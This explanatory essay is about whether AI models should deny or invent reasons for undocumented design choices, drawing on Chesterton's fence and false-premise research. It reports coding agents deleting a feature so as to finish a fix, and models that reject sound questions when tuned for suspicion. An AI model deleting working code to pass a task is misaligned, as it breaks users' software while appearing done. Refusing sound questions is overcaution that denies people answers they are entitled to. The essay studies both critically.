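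Someone with a few questions about a club's rules should paste in the minutes and add the sentence, since this takes almost no effort and they probably can't retrain the model. A company whose assistant comments on code for thousands of programmers can give it the commit history and add the sentence to every prompt. If the assistant still invents reasons for a substantial share of random-choice items, training is worth the expense, because the company can't check every comment.

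## Keeping models from denying real purposes

A model that has learned to say "no reason is recorded" may also say it when there is a reason. Much of the harm comes from people acting on that answer. A programmer who is told that nothing explains the 37-second wait may cut it to five seconds. In the firewall version of the example, the first few retries would then fail every time a connection dropped.

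### Chesterton's fence

The best-known warning against this mistake is in *The Thing*, a 1929 book of essays by the English writer Chesterton. He imagines a fence across a road and a reformer who says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses permission for that reason, and tells the first to come back after working out what the fence is for.

The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* discusses a shorter version of his rule, "Don't ever take a fence down until you know the reason", which John F. Kennedy attributed to Chesterton in a 1945 notebook. The original is more permissive than that sounds. Someone who knows how a thing arose may remove it after deciding that its purposes were bad, have become bad, or "are no longer served".

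Chesterton's argument depends on somebody having put the fence there deliberately. "The gate or fence did not grow there," he writes, and "some person had some reason" for it. But a village street may more or less grow, as walkers, carters and house builders follow those who came before. Somebody chose to add the 37-second delay, so the delay probably has a purpose, but any delay needs a number, and the choice of 37 may have been arbitrary.

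Chesterton also treats "what is the use of it?" and "why did people put it there?" as nearly the same question. He then defends the family, largely by describing what families do well now. Benefits like these may be good reasons to keep something, but they don't show why it arose.

Taken literally, the advice would also protect anything whose reason is lost. If the records don't give the reason for 37 and the author has forgotten it, thinking harder will not recover it. The programmer then has to consider how likely it is that there was a reason, and how much harm a mistake would do.

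### Before changing the 37 seconds

The lack of a recorded reason is weak evidence that a choice had none. Sun and colleagues found a stated need for only 34 of 63 software commits. If all 63 had one, programmers record their real reasons about 54% of the time. If the odds that a choice had a reason start out even, finding none in the records would raise the probability that there was none to 1/(1 + 0.46), or about 68%. Even that is probably too high, because programmers may explain single numbers less often than whole changes.

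AI agents can lose real rules this way without denying them. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote an old business system. It kept the rules that were explicit in the code but dropped some that were hidden in optional settings. It also dropped two unexplained filters that let through only ID numbers above zero.

Agents may also delete code because that is the easiest way to finish a task. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to fix problems in newly written features. Working alone, Anthropic's Fable model removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs (35%). When a program reported deletions, agents usually repaired the code instead, but in six runs the agent did not restore the feature.

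Leaving everything alone also has drawbacks. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026) points out that needless code gives reviewers more to read and future agents more to reason about. *RepoClean* (2026) tests whether agents can remove obsolete code, and finds that one difficulty is preserving the parts a program still needs.

*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes how agents at the delivery company DoorDash remove old settings. Each agent finds every reference to the setting, edits a separate copy of the code, and checks that the program still builds and passes its tests. The tests must also run at least 95% of the changed lines. Most of this works for a constant as well, with some additions:

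1. Trace the reason through the project's records.
2. Search for anything that relies on the number, such as another program that gives up after 40 seconds.
3. Make the change in a separate copy and run the original tests, not versions that an agent has edited.
4. Try the new value under real conditions, including a dropped connection on the office network.
5. Change one machine first, and keep the old value ready.

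Tests alone are not enough. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), an agent rewrote working code in 20 runs to match an outdated instruction file. The projects' original tests failed in 17 of those runs but gave no warning in the other three. A test on a programmer's laptop would miss the problem because it wouldn't go through the office firewall, but step 4 would reveal it even if issue 88 had been lost.

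Keeping the 37-second delay if it is needlessly long makes users wait about an extra half minute per dropped connection, while cutting it if it is necessary makes them lose the connection. With a 68% chance that there was no reason for the delay, cutting it is better on average only if the loss from being wrong is less than 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, times the gain from being right. An afternoon without connections would be a far greater loss than that. Trying the change on one machine makes the possible loss much smaller, so it may be more useful than another hour of searching for a reason.

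### Suspicious models and sound questions

A developer who makes a model more suspicious of false premises risks making it reject true ones as well. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen measured this in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, using four sets of questions that each contain both kinds:

- (QA)² has questions that people typed into a search engine.
- CREPE has questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.
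- Syn-QA² has pairs built from database facts by swapping names. One question asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
- Cancer-Myth has questions about cancer that a model wrote and doctors checked.

The researchers compared plain answering with methods that tell the model to look for false assumptions, tune its instructions automatically, or have it list a question's presuppositions and check each one. They also tried switching off parts of a model and training it on example answers. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the model clearly corrected the question's false premise or, if the question had none, simply answered it.

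The table shows how often answers to the Cancer-Myth questions scored 5 when the models had no documents to consult. Gemini 3 Flash is the strongest model in the study, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small open one.

| Method | Gemini, false premise | Gemini, sound | Qwen, false premise | Qwen, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answering | 29% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Telling the model to point out any errors | 54% | 55% | 6% | 85% |
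| Listing presuppositions and checking each | 57% | 63% | 28% | 56% |
| Asking first whether the question has a false assumption | 92% | 5% | 75% | 0% |
| Instructions tuned on false-premise questions | 97% | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Instructions tuned on both kinds | 50% | 96% | Not tested | Not tested |

For nearly all the models and question sets, the methods that caught the most false premises usually did worst on sound questions. Tuning on both kinds of question came closest to avoiding this trade-off on Cancer-Myth. It worked less well on Syn-QA², where Gemini outright rejected 27% to 33% of sound questions after this tuning, compared with 8% to 13% under plain answering.

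Training Qwen on example answers made it reject every sound question in Cancer-Myth. The false-premise questions in the training examples were about cancer, but the sound questions came from a general science test, so the model may have learned to reject questions about cancer. When both kinds of example came from the same Reddit forum, 92% of Qwen's answers to sound questions scored 5, but it caught few false premises.

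### Checkers that reject what they cannot prove

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues tested the checking step separately. They gave models presuppositions already known to be true or false and asked for a one-word verdict, "true" or "false". Without documents, Gemini rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions from Cancer-Myth but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. Qwen rejected 96 of the false ones and accepted 18 of the true ones.

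The researchers conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't verify. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it gave them no "I can't tell" option. For Ostley's benches, such a checker would turn "the minutes give no reason for dark red" into "the council had no reason for dark red". A checker for design choices needs a third verdict, such as "not supported by these records".

Wrong rejections also become more likely when a question has several presuppositions, because rejecting any one of them is enough to reject the question. On Syn-QA², Gemini accepted 74% of true presuppositions when given no documents. If its errors were independent, it would accept a question with two true presuppositions about 55% of the time.

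More evidence did not always help. Qwen accepted 26% of the true presuppositions in Syn-QA² without documents, 32% with the four most relevant passages, and 9% with all of them. Someone using a small model is therefore better off pasting in the relevant page of the minutes than the whole archive.

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner found a similar problem using 240 of the Reddit questions. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama 3.1 8B objected to 74% of the questions that contained one and 57% of the sound ones. It objected, for example, that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B objected to 76% of the questions with false assumptions and 78% of the sound ones, so it did not distinguish between them.

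Wagner then trained a small program to read Llama's internal activity and estimate whether each question was sound. Llama received the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the program rated most doubtful. It objected to 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. It caught fewer false premises than before but was better at telling the two kinds apart, with d′ rising from about 0.47 to 0.88. This method requires access to the model's internal activity. Many of Llama's objections to false premises also still gave a wrong or unconfirmed correction.

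### How common false premises are

Whether a more suspicious model gives better answers overall depends on how many questions have a false premise. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false premise in about 13%. They use this share to weight the two scores:

total = share × score on false-premise questions + (1 − share) × score on sound questions

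Suppose plain answering scores 2.0 on questions with a false premise and 4.8 on sound ones, while a suspicious method scores 4.5 and 3.5. If 13% of questions have a false premise, plain answering averages 0.13 × 2.0 + 0.87 × 4.8 = 4.44, and the suspicious method averages 0.13 × 4.5 + 0.87 × 3.5 = 3.63.

| Share with a false premise | Plain answering | Suspicious method |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.44 | 3.63 |
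| 25% | 4.10 | 3.75 |
| 34.2% | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| 50% | 3.40 | 4.00 |

The suspicious method gains 2.5 points on each false-premise question and loses 1.3 on each sound one, so it scores higher overall only when the share of false-premise questions is above 1.3/(1.3 + 2.5), or about 34%.

From their own results, the researchers conclude that plain answering is best at a 13% share. But in the published scores for Gemini on Cancer-Myth, plain answering and the instructions tuned on both kinds of question tie at that share, each averaging 4.65 across the different amounts of evidence. At any larger share, the tuned instructions would score higher.

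The estimate that 13% of questions have false premises is uncertain. With 100 questions, the Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 21%, and a second round of labelling agreed with the first on only 85% of the questions. Earlier researchers found false premises in 21% and 25% of two other sets of natural questions. The share may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where people asking questions often know little about the subject.

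### The share for local design choices

Nobody appears to have measured how often people ask for the purpose of a choice that has no documented purpose. The share of such questions could easily be more than 13%, since 46% of the commits in Sun and colleagues' sample had no stated need, and people have little reason to ask about a choice whose purpose is obvious. But questions about famous buildings or well-run projects may mostly have recorded answers.

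A company can estimate the share for its own assistant:

1. Draw 100 "why" questions about design choices at random from the questions people have asked it.
2. Spend up to half an hour tracing each one, and give it one of the six reason statuses.
3. Have a second person trace 30 of them without seeing the first person's answers.
4. Report the share without a documented purpose, and count separately any cases where somebody could not open a relevant record.

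This takes up to 65 hours of work. A result of 46% would have a margin of error of about ten points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 13% but not always from 40%. Separate figures for code, rules and places would need more questions. The share in a test set can't be used instead, because the test builder chose it.

### Choosing how cautious to be

The weighted score counts a point lost on either kind of question equally, but the consequences can differ greatly. If a model invents a reason for the club's Thursday deadline, the club may keep an inconvenient day. If it denies the real reason, the club may move the deadline to Friday afternoon, and the treasurer can't bank the fees until Monday. Both mistakes are easy to undo. With code, people may keep a slow program for years because of an invented purpose, or quickly break a working one because the model denied a real purpose.

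In the signal detection example, making the model more cautious cut its invention rate from 60% to 30% but raised the share of real purposes it missed from 10% to 30%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many questions are about choices without a documented purpose and how much harm each error does. If 46% of questions are about such choices, the change prevents about 14 inventions per 100 questions and adds about 11 missed purposes, so it is worthwhile if a missed purpose does less than about 1.3 times as much harm as an invention. If 13% are, it prevents about four inventions and adds about 17 missed purposes, so a missed purpose would have to do less than about a quarter as much harm.

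By this reasoning, an assistant that answers visitors' questions about an old town can be quite suspicious of supposed purposes, since its answers will rarely lead anyone to demolish anything. An assistant that edits code should be slower to conclude that something has no purpose, and should not delete it just because no reason is recorded.

A developer can also set a separate limit for each type of error. Wagner set one for answers to unanswerable questions and another for wrong answers to answerable ones. Llama met both limits and still gave 12 of the 16 correct answers in the final test when it used one threshold for whether a question was answerable and another for confidence in the answer. With a single confidence threshold, it gave only five. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that one general level of caution may suppress many good answers.

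Much of the trade-off comes from forcing a choice between stating a purpose and denying one. When the evidence is weak, the model can report how far it goes:

| Evidence about the 37 seconds | Answer |
|---|---|
| The code review gives the reason | "It was the shortest delay that always got past the firewall, according to the code review." |
| A 2014 manual says the firewall refuses connections for 30 seconds, but nothing links it to the delay | "The firewall may be the reason, since it refused connections for 30 seconds. I found nothing that confirms this, so test before shortening the delay." |
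| The author remembers a firewall problem, but no record mentions it | "The author remembers a firewall problem. I found no record of it from the time." |
| The commit history is silent, and the model can't open the issues | "I found no reason in the commit history, but I couldn't open the issues. Check them before changing the number." |
| The programmer wrote "anything over 30 will do, so 37" | "The programmer picked 37 arbitrarily but wanted more than 30. The note doesn't explain why." |
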